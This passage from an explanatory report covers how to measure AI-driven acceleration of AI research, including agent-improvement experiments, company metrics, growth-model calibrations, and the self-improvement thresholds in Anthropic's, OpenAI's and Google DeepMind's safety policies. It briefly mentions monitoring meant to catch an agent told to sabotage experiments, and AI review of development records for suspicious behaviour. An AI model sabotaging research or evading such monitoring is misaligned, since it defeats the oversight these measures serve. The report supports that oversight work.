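The remedy is to test the winner again and use only the new scores. Testing each of the 100 candidates once and the winner 20 more times takes 120 runs, compared with 2,000 for testing every candidate 20 times. The best candidate may still lose because of an unlucky first score.

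This calculation also gives a rough check on AIDE². If repeated grades of the same agent had a standard deviation of 0.005, the best of 99 equally good rewrites would score about 0.0125 above average by luck. The main run's grade rose by 0.075, six times as much, so luck in the grading is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

A test needs to repeat the whole chain of generations, rather than only the final test, because early luck carries over to later generations. This carryover is partly why the comparison of two improvers in AIDE² was inconclusive. Ten chains of four generations contain forty generations in total, but they provide only ten independent results for the fourth generation.

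### What to measure inside a company

Nobody can run this test on a whole AI company. A new generation of models takes months to build, and the company changes its staff, chips and data in the meantime. It also can't go back and build the same model a second time with no help from AI.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies could track instead. The table lists those most directly relevant to recursive self-improvement and one way each could mislead.

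| Metric | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | The pace of algorithmic progress | More staff and chips also speed it up |
| People alone, AI alone and the two together on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the result | The groups of people differ from one test to the next |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work AI has taken over | People may fill the time saved with less useful work |
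| How the company divides its computing power | How much goes to running agents | Agents can run for hours and achieve little |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labor | The share also rises when experiments get larger |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Whether the company needs fewer people | Layoffs can have other causes |

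Most of the other metrics concern oversight, such as how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how many defects get past human review, and whether the company's monitoring would catch an agent told to sabotage an experiment. They can also help interpret a speedup. If agents produce twice as much code but three times as many defects, the time people spend fixing those defects will offset some of the apparent progress.

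Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is reliable and that several together are more informative. They also expect companies to consider some of the numbers sensitive, so they suggest that governments collect these confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

Cunningham and colleagues' growth model is missing numbers that they want companies to publish: the training compute of models released since 2024, efficiency gains at several scales, and yearly research spending, divided among people, experiments and agents. They found no public data on agents' share of that spending. They also want to know what a given amount of spending on agents, people or mixed teams achieves on real training problems, which would amount to an expenditure horizon for a company's own research.

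The missing share matters a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues calculate growth in research effort as an average of the growth in each input, weighted by the company's spending on that input. Suppose that in one year algorithmic efficiency, staff and compute for experiments all triple, while compute for agents grows 100-fold.

| Agents' share of research spending | Growth in research effort | Returns to research | Extra effort needed per ECI point |
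|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1 times | 0.97 | 16% |
| 20% | 6 times | 0.61 | 25% |

The last column gives the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which looks further away if agents already take a fifth of the budget. But better models would then also contribute more. Cunningham and colleagues' spending-based estimate implies that each ECI point would add 3 to 6 percent to research effort, compared with at most 0.3 percent if agents took 1 percent of the budget. The threshold and the company's distance from it therefore both depend on the agents' share of the budget, which is unpublished.

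### Experiments that a company could run

A company could measure the effect of better models directly by randomly giving some teams its newest model and others an older one. If the newer model scores four ECI points higher, the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies that its teams would need to do about 1.85 times as much research for acceleration to sustain itself. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speedup over 16 points, which corresponds to only about 1.4 times over four points. A trial that could distinguish 1.4 from 1.85 would be more informative than any survey so far, provided the teams didn't share their results or the better model.

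A second experiment, proposed by Cunningham and colleagues, would give teams random amounts of research labor and experiment compute. They suggest using AI labor instead of human labor to make it cheaper.

Another advantage of using agents is that a company can easily increase their number tenfold. The table shows how much faster a team would progress with more labor and the same experiment compute. It assumes the initial weights in Greenblatt's formula, 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute.

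| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the labor | Ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 times | 4.8 times |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Doubling the labor would hardly distinguish the first three cases, because a single team's results vary by much more than 10 percent. A tenfold increase would separate them clearly. But if copies of one model duplicated each other's work, the results could look like those of a chip shortage. Giving some of the teams extra experiment compute would help distinguish the two, since more chips would relieve a shortage but do little about duplication.

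### Thresholds in company policies

A company with all these measurements would still have to decide when to act on them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that Chan and colleagues' metrics lag behind events and don't specify the level at which automation becomes too risky. Companies' safety policies do set thresholds, but define them differently.

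Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it made before AI contributed much. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of it, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

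Anthropic acknowledged that an earlier version of the policy could be read as requiring a doubling of either overall progress in AI or the productivity of its researchers. The difference is large, because by Greenblatt's formula researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress. The policy now refers to overall progress.

Even people with access to Anthropic's data have found the threshold hard to apply. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking it had not. Cotra concluded from METR's November findings that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

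On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers an observed or expected doubling.

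Including expectations is a sensible precaution, because benchmark scores can't show that research has sped up until the new models exist. Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

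Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic does commit to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy by the research organization GovAI. One plan Zinner describes is to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or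 not it plans to release the model.

A fivefold speedup comes late as a warning sign. If the pace of progress doubled every year, a company would reach twice its original pace after one year, having made about 1.4 years' worth of progress at the old rate. It would reach five times the original pace after 2.3 years, having made 5.8 years' worth, and confirming the speedup would take several more months.

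The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* raises other problems. OpenAI has not defined a "generation" of models or said how many months count as "several". It also judges for itself whether it has crossed the line, and self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside evaluator had assessed. The post proposes halting development when METR's time horizon passes two months. That threshold would be clearer, but two months of full-time work is more than 300 hours and METR considers its figures unreliable above 16 hours, so someone would first have to build a test with much longer tasks.

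OpenAI can still act before it is certain. In cybersecurity, another category of the framework, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached the Critical level. If it applied the same standard to self-improvement, the warning would come earlier.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that can do, at a similar cost, the work of any Google team improving AI. The framework doesn't give a number for "substantially", so the first level could start at a speedup of 1.3 times or at one of 3 times.

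The table compares how the Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds would work in four invented situations. It also lists the result a successor test would give in each, if someone could run one.

| Situation | Anthropic's threshold | OpenAI's Critical level | Successor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace once, with no further speedup | Met by mistake if more acceleration seems likely | Not met | One recursive gain, then none |
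| Extra chips alone double the pace | Not met, if Anthropic identifies the cause | Not met | No recursive gain |
| AI replaces all researchers, but progress is no faster | Met | Met only if the AI counts as superhuman | Could go either way |
| The pace is up by half, and each system is a better researcher than the last | Met only if Anthropic expects a doubling | Not met | A recursive gain in every generation |

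The last situation is the one that both thresholds are most likely to miss, although it is the clearest case of recursive self-improvement.
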